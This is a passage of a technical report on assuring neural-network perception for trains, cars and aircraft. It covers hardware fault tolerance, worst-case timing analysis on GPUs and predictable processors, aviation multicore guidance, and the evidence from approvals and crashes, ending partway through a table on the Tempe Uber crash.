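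Error correction protects the connection to memory in both modes, and a majority vote combines the outputs of three copies of the small controller. These additions enlarge the accelerator by 15%. On a representative layer, performance mode reduces throughput by 5% and redundancy mode by 48% compared with the unprotected version. A complete network that detects whether a small picture contains a person took 2.9 milliseconds in performance mode and 5.2 in redundancy mode.

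The researchers injected 100,000 faults into a detailed circuit simulation of each version, for each of two layer types. In the unprotected version, 6.5% to 7.6% of injections produced wrong results, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% in redundancy mode. Most of the remaining errors came from faults in the majority voters or the error-correction circuits.

This is strong evidence about the circuit design, though the tests used single small layers and counted any wrong number, even if it wouldn't change a detection. They also flipped only one bit or signal at a time, so they don't show how well a one-cycle delay (two billionths of a second) protects against a longer disturbance. Both halves receive the same stream of weights, so if a weight is wrong when it arrives, they will produce the same wrong result.

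ZuSE-KI-mobil is a German project to build an AI chip for cars and drones, with BMW among its partners. Kempf, Hoefer and colleagues described the design in 2023 in *The ZuSE-KI-Mobil AI Accelerator SoC*. Two processor cores in lockstep supervise the chip's safety functions. For layers that are sensitive to faults, the accelerator does each calculation twice, several clock cycles apart, and swaps neighbouring rows and columns of the array in between so that a broken unit handles different numbers the second time. If the results differ, the accelerator raises an alarm, and another part of the system handles the response.

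The design by Kempf and colleagues should detect permanent faults as well as brief ones, and it needs little extra hardware because it reuses the same array. Less sensitive layers can run once, at full speed. But Kempf and colleagues did not report how many faults the design detects, and the chip had not yet been manufactured.

The same project found that training a network to resist adversarial images almost doubled its failure rate when bits flipped. The training produced larger scaling factors in the 8-bit version of the network, so each flipped bit caused a larger error. A change to the training reduced the failure rate of one adversarially trained network by 25%.

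### Correct arithmetic and wrong answers

Fault injection and duplicate computation both compare a network's output with another output of the same network. If the network misses a man crouching between the rails when the hardware is working correctly, the reference output omits him, and a run with a flipped bit that also misses him counts as unaffected. Under the method used by Qutub and colleagues, a fault that made the detector find him would count as a corruption, because the number of missed objects had changed.

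A 96% reduction in wrong results therefore means the chip reproduces the network's intended output more reliably, but it doesn't measure how often that output matches the scene.

For a single detector, model errors appear to be a far larger problem than hardware faults, based on the available figures. The boat detector suffered 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ silent corruptions an hour at sea level. Under Gleirscher and colleagues' assumptions, one detector on the freight train would fail dangerously through misclassification about 1.7 × 10⁻³ times an hour, or 50,000 times as often. The two systems differ and the train estimate is crude, but better hardware protection would hardly change the total failure rate unless model errors first became thousands of times rarer.

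## Timing evidence for GPUs and predictable accelerators

A detector can recognise a person on the track and still fail because its answer comes too late, even if the chip makes no errors. A safety case therefore needs the network's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take, but suppliers usually quote the average. GPU buyers rarely have enough information to calculate the worst case themselves.

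### Why the same network takes different times

The train's detector carries out the same operations in the same order for every image. Pearce, Yang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why such a computation should be hard to time (*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, 2020). Most of the variation in running time comes from the computer.

One cause is memory. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Reading a weight takes a few nanoseconds if it is in the cache and perhaps a hundred if the chip must fetch it from main memory. The cache's contents depend on what the chip did before. Other programs can also cause delays, called interference, by pushing the weights out of a shared cache or keeping the connection to main memory busy.

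A GPU's scheduler assigns work to processing units as they become free, so the order of the work can change from run to run. A chip can also lower its clock frequency when it gets hot, and a drop from 1.5 to 1 GHz makes every calculation take 50% longer.

Manufacturing defects can also make timing differ between two chips sold as the same product, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean. Large chips often have a few defective regions, which manufacturers may switch off before selling the chips. Data then has to go around those regions, so its route can differ from chip to chip. That might explain why Doran and colleagues measured different computing times on two similar Nvidia boards.

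The content of an image affects processing time only in post-processing. A detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, and a final step compares them in pairs to delete duplicates. For n boxes this can take n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. An image of a crowded platform therefore takes longer to process than one of an empty track, and so does an image for which a hardware fault has produced many false boxes. Designers can limit the work to 44,850 comparisons by keeping only the 300 most confident boxes, but one of the discarded boxes may contain a distant person.

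### Average, 99th percentile and worst case

Pearce and colleagues ran a small steering network a million times on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. With TensorFlow Lite, a popular program for running networks on small devices, a run took 0.096 milliseconds on average, but the slowest took 2.269 milliseconds, about 24 times as long. Their own simpler code averaged 0.98 milliseconds, and its slowest run took 1.401 milliseconds. The simpler code is therefore the better choice when every run must meet a deadline, even though its average time is about ten times as long.

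Engineers often report the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 out of 100 runs finish. This is more informative than an average, but it does not show how long the remaining runs take. A train camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and 360 of those would take longer than the 99th percentile to process.

The slowest run in a test does not establish the worst case either, although Pearce and colleagues call it that in their comparison. A million images cover only about 28 hours of driving, and a combination of heat, memory traffic and other tasks that would cause a slower run may not have occurred in that time.

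### A time budget from camera to brake

The time budget below is for a freight train that travels at 120 km/h, takes ten images a second and compares the outputs of three different networks. The times are invented to show how the parts add up. Each network has its own processor, and the three processors share one main memory.

| Step | Typical time (ms) | Upper bound (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image after the person comes into view | 50 | 100 |
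| Exposure and transfer to memory | 25 | 30 |
| Resizing the image | 4 | 6 |
| Slowest of the three networks, without interference | 45 | 70 |
| Interference from the other networks and tasks | 5 | 35 |
| Post-processing | 3 | 10 |
| Matching and voting | 1 | 4 |
| Message to the control computer and brake command | 17 | 45 |
| Total | 150 | 300 |

The train covers 5 metres in the typical case and 10 metres in the worst. It needs almost 800 metres to stop, so the extra 5 metres hardly matter. They matter much more for a car at 64 km/h, which covers over 5 metres in 300 milliseconds and needs to stop within about 21 metres.

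Delay becomes dangerous for the train when it accumulates. The steps from resizing to voting take up to 125 milliseconds, but a new image arrives every 100 milliseconds. Suppose heavy interference keeps the computer at 125 milliseconds per image for ten seconds. The camera takes 100 images in that time and the computer finishes 80. If the computer processes them in order, the next image is two seconds old, and the train has moved 67 metres since the camera took it. The designers should therefore make the computer discard old images and always take the newest. This limits the delay, but the networks process fewer images.

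Using three networks instead of one makes a late answer more likely. If each network misses its time limit on 1% of images, at least one of the three is late on up to 3% of images. How long the voter must wait depends on the voting rule. If any one network may trigger the brakes, the voter can report an obstacle as soon as one network detects it, but it needs all three answers before it can report a clear track. Under a majority rule, the voter needs only two matching answers, which helps when one network is slow by itself but not when a busy memory delays all three at once.

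Running the three networks on a single processor to save money would use more of the time budget. At 45 milliseconds each, they would take 135 milliseconds to run one after another, even if nothing delayed them.

### Three ways to estimate the worst case

Static timing analysis calculates an upper bound on a program's running time without running it. A tool reads the compiled program, maps every path the processor could take through it, uses a model of the processor to bound the time for each step, and adds up the times along the slowest path. Neural networks suit this method because their loops repeat a fixed number of times. For example, a layer that connects 100 inputs to 50 outputs needs 5,000 multiplications. If each multiplication, with its addition and memory access, takes at most 20 clock cycles in the model, the layer takes at most 100,000 cycles, or one millisecond at 100 MHz.

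This bound holds for every input, including untested ones, but only if the processor model is right and the tool can trace all the paths. According to Pearce and colleagues, an interpreter, an operating system or code written to run any network can make the paths very hard to trace. TensorFlow Lite needs Linux and its own runtime software, so they rule it out for static analysis. The bound must also include the time for recovery from hardware faults. Safe-NEureka, the satellite accelerator, repeats part of a calculation when its two copies disagree, so the analyst has to decide how many repeats to allow for per image.

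Engineers can estimate the worst-case running time without a processor model by running the program many times on the real chip, taking the longest time and adding a margin of, say, 20%. They assume that the tests came close to the worst conditions, which is hard to check on a chip whose scheduler they can't observe. Testing for long enough to avoid this assumption is impractical. Gleirscher and colleagues allow the train's detector 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. If every late image were dangerous, no more than about three in 10¹² could be late, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,400 years of recording without a late image. The real requirement is milder because a single late image is rarely dangerous, as the budget shows. But engineers still have to work out how many late images in a row the train can tolerate, and late images probably come in clusters.

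Probabilistic timing analysis tries to estimate from the same measurements how often runs will take longer than any yet observed. The analyst divides the runs into blocks, takes the longest time from each and fits a curve to these maxima using extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from a century of records. Suppose one run in 1,000 takes longer than 12 milliseconds, one in 10,000 longer than 13 and one in 100,000 longer than 14. If the proportion keeps falling tenfold with each extra millisecond, one run in 10¹² will take longer than 21 milliseconds.

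The extrapolation assumes that the runs are nearly independent, that they all follow the same distribution, and that conditions in service are no worse than in the test. Some researchers build caches that place data at random to make the first two assumptions more realistic. The third assumption is the weakest. If an ordinary run takes 11 milliseconds in a test where the chip never slows down, and the chip then halves its clock speed on a hot day in service, ordinary runs will take 22 milliseconds and almost every image will exceed the one-in-10¹² limit.

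Of the three methods, only static analysis can give a true upper bound, but it is also the hardest to apply to GPUs. Researchers have therefore tried to build processors that are easier to analyse statically.

### The Patmos bound of 2020

Pearce and colleagues wrote Keras2C, a tool that turns a trained network into plain C code that has fixed loops and runs without an operating system. They ran static analysis on this code for Patmos, a research processor designed to be easy to time. Patmos has one cache that loads whole functions at once and another reserved for temporary data, which makes it easier for the analysis tool to determine what is in each.

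The main example was a network that steers a one-tenth-scale racing car using lidar. The car needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. At top speed, it travels 24 centimetres in that time. The tool calculated that one run of the network would take at most 82.83 milliseconds on a single 50 MHz core. That leaves about 17 milliseconds for reading the sensor and adjusting the steering.

The result holds for fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an implied decimal place. With floating-point numbers, the bound rises to 3,235 milliseconds because the tool can't predict floating-point calculation times well and has to use worst-case estimates. The car might still meet its deadline in practice, but the analysis couldn't prove that it would.

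This proof covered a real steering network, but a tiny one with 24,320 connections. LeNet-5, a classic digit reader with 60,000 parameters, already had a bound of 752 milliseconds in fixed-point format. Daedalean's aircraft detectors need between 2 and 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each camera, according to Cima and colleagues. In the racing car example, Patmos guaranteed about 0.6 million operations a second, more than three million times too few.

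### How predictable hardware avoids interference

Faster predictable chips mostly use four ideas. The first is to replace caches with scratchpads, which are small local memories that the program fills. The hardware chooses what a cache keeps, so a read may be fast or slow. A scratchpad read always takes the same time because the program has already put the data there.

A time-sliced bus limits how long a core can wait for a shared connection. With four cores, each core gets every fourth time slot, whether or not the others are busy, so engineers can calculate its longest possible wait without knowing what the other cores are doing. However, each core gets only a quarter of the bandwidth, even when the other three are idle, and neural networks need a great deal of bandwidth.

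A third idea is to leave out speculation. Fast processors predict which instructions will come next, start them early and reorder them to avoid waiting. This creates timing anomalies, where an event that is quick by itself slows the whole program. For example, finding a number in the cache may let one instruction start early and occupy a multiplier that a more urgent instruction needs. The analyst can't get a safe bound on the running time by assuming the slowest case at every step. A processor that executes instructions strictly in order is slower on average but can avoid this problem.

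The fourth is a fixed schedule, which Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024) proposed in *Work-in-Progress* for a chip with many small vector processors. Each processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The compiler splits the network into pieces that fit into the scratchpads and assigns each piece to a core. A separate tool finds the worst-case time for every piece. The compiler then sets a start time for each calculation and memory transfer, so that only one transfer runs at a time.

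Suppose a transfer takes at most 1 millisecond and a calculation at most 3. Core 1 receives its data from 0 to 1 milliseconds and calculates until 4. Core 2 receives its data from 1 to 2 milliseconds and calculates until 5. Core 1 returns its result from 4 to 5 milliseconds and core 2 from 5 to 6. The layer always finishes at 6 milliseconds, even if the calculations end early. Analysts can read the bound for the whole network from the schedule, and the cores can share the memory's bandwidth more flexibly than with fixed slots.

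This works only if the order of operations doesn't depend on the image. That is true of standard image networks, but not of networks that skip multiplications by zero or skip layers for easy images. Post-processing also depends on the image, so the schedule has to reserve time for the largest permitted number of boxes. The 2024 design was a concept without measurements, aimed at medium-sized networks such as a small version of the YOLOv5 detector.

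### MultiVic

A year later, Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) built the processor on an FPGA and reported the first measurements in *MultiVic*. Each worker core combines a simple processor that executes instructions in order with Vicuna, a vector unit designed to be free of timing anomalies. A worker core can access only its own two scratchpads, one for instructions and one for data. A separate management core moves data between the scratchpads and main memory, using a copying circuit that no other core can control. Each scratchpad has two ports, so the management core can load new data without delaying the worker.

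Workers can't interfere with one another because no two of them can use a shared resource at the same time. Main memory is the only part whose response time still varies, so the schedule has to reserve the longest possible time for each memory access. This requires a worst-case model of the memory, which Kirschner and colleagues do not provide.

They compared four versions with a single large vector core. All five had the same total amount of data memory.

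| Worker cores | Data memory per core | Vector register | Highest clock frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (for comparison) | 1,024 KB | 2,048 bits | 149 MHz |
| 2 | 512 KB | 1,024 bits | 168 MHz |
| 4 | 256 KB | 512 bits | 169 MHz |
| 8 | 128 KB | 256 bits | 168 MHz |
| 16 | 64 KB | 128 bits | 118 MHz |

Smaller cores have shorter circuits and can run at a higher clock frequency. With 16 cores this advantage disappears, because the wiring between 34 scratchpads and the copying circuit becomes too crowded.

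The benchmark multiplied two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices 100 times on each version. Eight cores took a median of 728.5 million clock cycles, which is 4.33 seconds at 168 MHz. Sixteen cores needed a quarter fewer cycles but took 4.65 seconds because of their slower clock. The researchers ran all versions at 100 MHz and converted the cycle counts to seconds afterwards. Main memory does not speed up with the cores, so the real times at the higher frequencies would probably be somewhat longer.

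Kirschner and colleagues describe the variation between runs as very low compared with the median. It came from main memory and increased with the number of cores, because smaller blocks require more memory accesses. This is encouraging, but they measured the variation as a standard deviation, which doesn't give an upper limit. A hundred runs can show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of runs take longer than the slowest one measured. The benchmark also started each calculation as soon as the previous one had finished, instead of at a fixed time, so the measurements show that the hardware is steady but don't test the fixed schedule that would provide the guarantee. Nobody has yet published a worst-case time for a whole network on MultiVic, and the compiler that would produce one was still future work.

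The multicore versions use slightly more of the FPGA than the single vector core, mainly because each core adds its own control logic and instruction memory. The number of multiplier circuits stays about the same.

No measurements compare MultiVic with a GPU, but it is probably much slower. The benchmark consists of about 2.1 billion multiplications and additions, which the eight-core version performed at roughly 0.5 billion a second. Daedalean requires 4,000 to 10,000 times that rate for one camera. Manufacturing MultiVic as a custom chip would make it faster, though probably not by that much. Better software might help more. Judging by their width, the multipliers in the eight cores could complete at least 32 multiplications per clock cycle, but the benchmark achieved only about 1.5, presumably because the cores spent most of their time moving data.

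MultiVic is good evidence that designers can remove interference between cores without much extra hardware, but it is not yet evidence that such a chip could run the train's detector ten times a second.

### A contention test on a Jetson board

Most developers use commercial boards and hope that measurements will be good enough. Swami (2026) tested how much other work on the same chip delays a network in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*. He ran MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, separately on the GPU and CPU of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super. In the hardest test, background programs kept the CPU 75% busy, filled half the memory, used the disk and maintained four Bluetooth connections.

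The GPU took 10.6 milliseconds on average, with a 99th percentile of 10.9, and both figures hardly changed under any load. The CPU's average rose from 14.5 milliseconds on an otherwise idle board to 104.0 under full load, where its 99th percentile reached 165.1. About a quarter of the CPU runs under full load missed the 100-millisecond deadline that Swami set. The classifications stayed practically the same throughout, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed a difference between the two setups.

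Swami attributes the difference mainly to the GPU's separate, reserved access to memory. He may be right, but the test can't confirm it, because the GPU also ran different software from the CPU (TensorRT instead of ONNX Runtime) and used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Swami, an independent researcher working alone, published the results in a trade magazine, and no other team appears to have repeated the test.

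The background programs also loaded almost everything except the GPU. A car might run a lane detector, an obstacle detector and a driver monitor on one GPU, and these would compete for the GPU time that Swami left free. Each 99th percentile comes from 5,000 runs, so only the 50 slowest lie above it. The test used a classifier, which has no bounding boxes to sort, so it leaves out the part of a detector's work that grows with the number of objects.

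The test is still a useful warning, because the CPU setup looked fine on an idle board, averaging 14.5 milliseconds, but became seven times slower under a load that a real product might well produce. The opposite failure also occurs. In the proton test by Memon and colleagues, the accelerator kept producing outputs on schedule, but they were wrong.

### What aviation guidance asks of multicore chips

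Aviation has the most detailed guidance on interference. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) describes one acceptable way to show that software still has enough time when several cores work at once. The FAA issued an equivalent, *Use of Multi-Core Processors*, in January 2024. EASA's document applies if any software on the chip, or the chip itself, needs level A, B or C.

Applicants must first fix the chip's settings, such as which cores are active and whether the clock frequency may change. They then identify the interference channels, meaning every shared resource through which one program could delay another, and verify that their countermeasures work. At levels A and B, they must also show that all programs together never need more memory or bandwidth than the chip has, and that the system can detect and safely handle failures inside the chip. EASA suggests handling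 these failures with a "safety net" outside the chip, which could be as simple as a watchdog.

The rules for worst-case execution time depend on partitioning. If partitioning prevents programs from taking each other's memory or computing time, applicants may find each program's worst-case time separately. Otherwise, for each program, they must either mitigate the interference or determine the worst-case time by analysis and confirm it on the real chip with all the software running. EASA considers simulation less likely to reveal problems than testing on the real chip, because it may not represent the chip's internal mechanisms accurately.

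At level C, applicants may skip the interference analysis if they test everything together, unless the safety analysis requires strict partitioning. Because EASA currently limits neural networks to level C, many of them could use this option. It is unavailable if the same chip also hosts a level A or B program, since the most critical program determines which objectives apply. Moving a network to its own chip may therefore save more work than any improvement to the network.

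The guidance assumes that each program stays on the core where it started. It exempts cores in lockstep, as well as graphics processors that are controlled by another core and connect to it only through the kind of data bus common in aircraft. A separate graphics card might qualify, but a chip like the Jetson would not, because its CPU and GPU share main memory.

EASA's AMC 20-152A, introduced in *AMC-20 Amendment 19* (2020), covers the electronic hardware itself, as does its American counterpart, the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). Both deal with off-the-shelf chips as well as custom ones. The FAA classes any off-the-shelf chip with graphics processing or several processing elements as complex, and considers it impractical to verify all the configurations of such a chip. Instead, applicants must have access to the chip's manuals and lists of known errors,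 assess which of those errors matter, and identify how the functions they use could fail. If the manufacturer has not qualified the chip's microcode (built-in control software) along with the chip, applicants must show in another way that the microcode is acceptable. At levels A and B, they must also show that unused functions can't disturb the ones in use.

For custom chips, including designs on FPGAs, applicants must verify that electrical signals arrive within one clock cycle across the full range of temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing differences. A chip such as MultiVic could pass this check and still need a separate calculation of how many cycles the neural network takes.

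### Why Daedalean avoided GPUs

Cima and colleagues devote an appendix to whether a GPU could meet these requirements. It describes the experience of Daedalean, which chose FPGAs for its aircraft detectors. The main obstacle was secrecy, as GPU makers treat the equivalent of a user manual as a trade secret. Daedalean also knew of no system for notifying users about design errors. The company signed confidentiality agreements and reverse-engineered parts of an open-source driver, but still didn't get enough information to complete its work.

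Microcode was a particular problem. One AMD chip family needs about 650 kilobytes of it to control the power supply and schedule work, which both affect timing. Without the manufacturer's full cooperation, Daedalean could not predict how the chip would react to heat or cold. A GPU can also take over the connection to main memory and delay the CPU, and the company expected that preventing this might require extra hardware outside the GPU.

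The exact program that runs on the GPU may be uncertain, because neural-network software often contains many variants of the same calculation, tries them all on the chip and keeps the fastest. Developers can fix the program by making this choice before delivery, but the resulting code is barely readable for a reviewer.

The appendix also gives reasons for optimism. The cores within one block of a GPU run the same instructions on different data, nearly in step, which should make worst-case analysis simpler than for several independent CPU cores. A network uses only a few kinds of calculation, so engineers could measure each one systematically and build a good model of its timing. Cima and colleagues conclude that applying AMC 20-193 to a GPU is hard but not infeasible.

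Daedalean had already invested in FPGAs when it wrote the appendix in May 2021, against a draft of AMC 20-193. According to EASA's web page for *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), the first edition left the appendix out for confidentiality, so it became public only in January 2024. Some manufacturers may have become more open since the appendix was written. But the difficulties it describes are specific and mostly concern missing documents, which better measurements can't replace.

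### What vendors mean by "certified"

Suppliers now advertise GPU products for this market. Military Embedded Systems' *Lynx offers LYNX MOSA.ic.AI deployment platform for mission-critical environments* (2026) relays a press release in which Lynx Software Technologies describes a "certified GPU software stack" and says the product offers a clear path to certifying AI systems. The announcement names no certificate, issuing authority or assurance level, and gives no worst-case time for any network. Lynx may have good evidence that it shows to customers, but outsiders cannot check the claim from the announcement.

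ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024) reprints the company's statement that the FAA approved a cockpit display whose processor uses all its cores at once, for software of every assurance level. If the statement is accurate, Collins has satisfied the FAA that it controls interference on a multicore chip, which suggests that the requirements of AMC 20-193 are attainable. But the approval covers a display with a multicore CPU, and the statement doesn't mention a neural network or a GPU used for AI.

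The FAA and EASA approve aircraft, engines and equipment, so a supplier that calls its software "certified" usually means that the software was part of an approved product or comes with documents that would support an approval. For a GPU driver, those documents would show that its developers followed the required process. They could not give a worst-case time for a train's or aircraft's detector, because that time depends on the network, the maximum number of boxes it may output, the clock settings and everything else the buyer runs on the same chip.

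## Evidence from approvals, accidents and recalls

Approvals show what evidence an authority has accepted for a real product, and accidents show how a design behaved in a situation its builders had not planned for. Aviation offers little of either. Its best-documented agreement with a regulator concerns a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes and does not perceive anything outside the aircraft. Most of the useful evidence comes from road vehicles, because they have covered tens of millions of miles with learned perception and their regulators publish crash and recall files.

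### The Collins altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace built a function that suggests an optimal cruising altitude to the pilots, who decide whether to follow the advice. It uses a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders (minimum performance standards for types of equipment).

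Collins chose the function because it was harmless. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, told an industry panel that the aim was to test the certification path, which took more than a year of direct work with the FAA. One of the three people who wrote the more detailed account also works for Collins, so both descriptions of the project's success come at least partly from the company.

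An agreed means of compliance sets out which evidence the FAA will accept, but it does not show that any airliner carries the function. Even an authorisation under a technical standard order covers only the equipment, and installing it in an aircraft requires a separate approval.

The case also provides little evidence about perception. Engineers can presumably compare the network with the known algorithm it replaces on as many inputs as they like. A runway detector has no such reference, because an algorithm that found every runway would make the network unnecessary.

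### The first European approvals

Bezzecchi and colleagues also wrote that EASA expected to grant its first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025. The leading candidate was a camera-based traffic detector from Daedalean, the Swiss company that had chosen FPGAs over GPUs.

The traffic detector's certification date has moved many times. An old Daedalean roadmap scheduled level C certification of the detector and a landing aid for 2023, followed in 2024 by a level B version that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 for the detector. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency's framework made a first certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). By June 2025 AIN (2025) gave the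 date as the end of that year, for one version for aeroplanes and another for helicopters. According to an apparently machine-written background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Soudain expected early 2026. The level B landing system would now exceed EASA's initial limit for neural networks.

*Daedalean PilotEye*, an October 2025 article from the American pilots' association AOPA, reported that the detector had passed two of four audits and that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. The audits normally cover planning, development, verification and a final review, so the detector had not yet passed verification, when the authorities examine the test results. That is probably the hardest stage for a neural network.

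Destinus (2026), a maker of military drones and missiles, announced in January that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It promised to continue the civil work, but most of its announcement is about defence, and Daedalean's former chief executive now runs military programmes. The announcement also calls Daedalean's technology "certified", without naming a certificate.

In July 2026 EASA approved a system for Embraer's E2 airliners that warns the crew when the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026). Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had expected the first AI approvals to go to this kind of system and then to traffic detection, but the E2 system does not appear to be an AI system. Neither AIN's article nor de Vries (2026), in *EASA Certifies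 Embraer's Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*, mentions machine learning. AIN mentions only "predictive algorithms", and de Vries describes a calculation of landing performance from the aircraft's energy, which conventional software can do.

The expected approvals had probably not arrived by early October 2026, at least for perception. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA wrote that AI was "being explored" to assist aircrew, and named no approved system. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a report on the agency's AI conference that month, describes demonstrations and proposed rules but mentions no approval. These omissions are not proof, but EASA would have had good reason to mention it if it had just certified the first neural network in a cockpit.

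### How much the aircraft would rely on the network

A component receives credit in a safety case when the case relies on it to prevent accidents. Daedalean's traffic detector would probably have received only modest credit, because the pilot keeps looking out of the window and other equipment keeps working. The company's chief executive told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the detector also uses ADS-B and FLARM, two systems through which aircraft broadcast their positions by radio. A radio receiver and a camera have very little in common, so they should complement each other well.

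However, the pair exists only when the other aircraft transmits. AOPA illustrates why a pilot would want the detector with a glider that has neither radio system, which only the camera network and the pilot's eyes can find. Birds and parachutes don't transmit either. When asked about redundancy, the chief executive said that the system supports several cameras and that each still works with insects or dust on part of the lens. That deals with blocked lenses, but not with a glider that the network fails to recognise in a clean image.

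Vision-based landing is further from approval. AIN (2025) reported in May that Daedalean had tested a positioning and landing system with the helicopter maker Leonardo. Daedalean also says that a helicopter flew a 130-kilometre circuit without satellite navigation and finished it with optical landing guidance. For helipads, the system can look for a printed symbol similar to a QR code. This makes assurance easier because the symbol, unlike a runway in haze, has an exact specification, but the symbol must first be painted on the helipad. In the United States, an FAA report by Paul, Prince and colleagues uses AI-assisted runway alignment, which is not an approved product, as a research case for building safety arguments.

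### Trains without a learned lookout

Australia's rail safety regulator approved Rio Tinto's driverless AutoHaul freight trains in 2018. They carry iron ore across a remote part of Western Australia, supervised from a control centre in Perth. Safety is easier to assure on this line because few people live near it and the company upgraded its level crossings and fitted them with cameras. The safety case appears to depend on these measures and on conventional train control, without a neural network to keep watch in the driver's place.

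Railways that have bought learned obstacle detection mostly use it to assist a driver. Israel Railways, for example, ordered camera systems from Rail Vision that warn the driver of obstacles ahead. The driver must still watch the track, so the railway can benefit from correct alarms without having to prove how often the network misses someone. No railway authority appears to have published an approval that lets such a detector replace the driver on an open main line, which is the role Gleirscher and colleagues had in mind for their freight train.

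### What developers put in their cars

In the United States, car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a vehicle's perception system before sale. States can also require permits for driverless operation, as California does. European authorities approve such systems in advance. In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which could drive in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h while the driver did something else. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, along with duplicate steering, brakes and power supply. The approval covers the complete function in its permitted conditions and gives no separate reliability figure for any neural network.

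Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a chip or operating system for an assumed use and have an assessor certify that it meets, for example, the ASIL D requirements for that use. The car maker must then check that its own use matches the assumptions. The certificate does not cover the neural network that the car maker trains and loads onto the chip.

Developers disagree about what redundancy a driverless car needs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes its design in a 2021 safety report. A second computer runs all the time and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Backup braking, steering and power supplies protect against other hardware failures. Separate collision-avoidance systems, the backup most relevant to model errors, watch the road close to the car in case the main system misses something. Waymo does not say in the report how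 often these systems caught something the main system had missed, so the report is only the company's description of its own design.

Waymo combines data from all its sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Its fifth-generation cars have 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, while the sixth generation has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Combining sensors usually makes detection more accurate, because a faint shape in the camera image and a few lidar points may together be enough to detect a person. But a mistake in the shared software can make the result wrong even when every sensor has measured correctly.

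Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, uses one subsystem that drives with cameras only and another that drives with radar and lidar only. Each must be able to drive the car without the other. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye gave the mathematical case for this separation in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They assume that two subsystems, each wrong with probability at most p, are wrong together with probability at most cp², where c is a constant. This is a weaker assumption than full independence. A majority vote among three subsystems then fails with probability at most 3cp². If c is 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows each subsystem to fail about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which takes only on the order of 10⁵ hours of driving to test.

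The vote's failure rate depends on c. If the subsystems' errors have a correlation ρ, then c is about 1 + ρ/p, so for a given correlation it grows as the subsystems get better. With a correlation of 0.01 and the error rate above, c is about 550, and the vote's failure rate rises from 10⁻⁹ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The lowest correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between ordinarily trained networks was far higher than 0.01. Camera and lidar errors may well be much less correlated than those of two camera networks, but Mobileye would have to show this, and testing each channel separately for 10⁵ hours would not be enough to show it.

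Tesla, by contrast, stopped fitting radar to its Model 3 and Model Y in North America in 2021 and began removing ultrasonic sensors the following year, so its driving software relies on cameras. In 2019 it presented a driving computer with two identical chips, so that the car could keep driving if one failed. The second chip doesn't protect against glare, because glare degrades the camera images that both chips receive.

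Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software can't tell which is right when they disagree. This is a real problem, and every voting rule has to accept some misses or false alarms to resolve it. But removing the second sensor only hides the problem, because a camera-only car can still miss a person in low sun and has no other sensor to reveal the mistake. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA is investigating whether the software can detect and respond to poor visibility. Its decision to investigate was not a finding that the cameras caused the crashes.

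### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own cameras, radars and lidar, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
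|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
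| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

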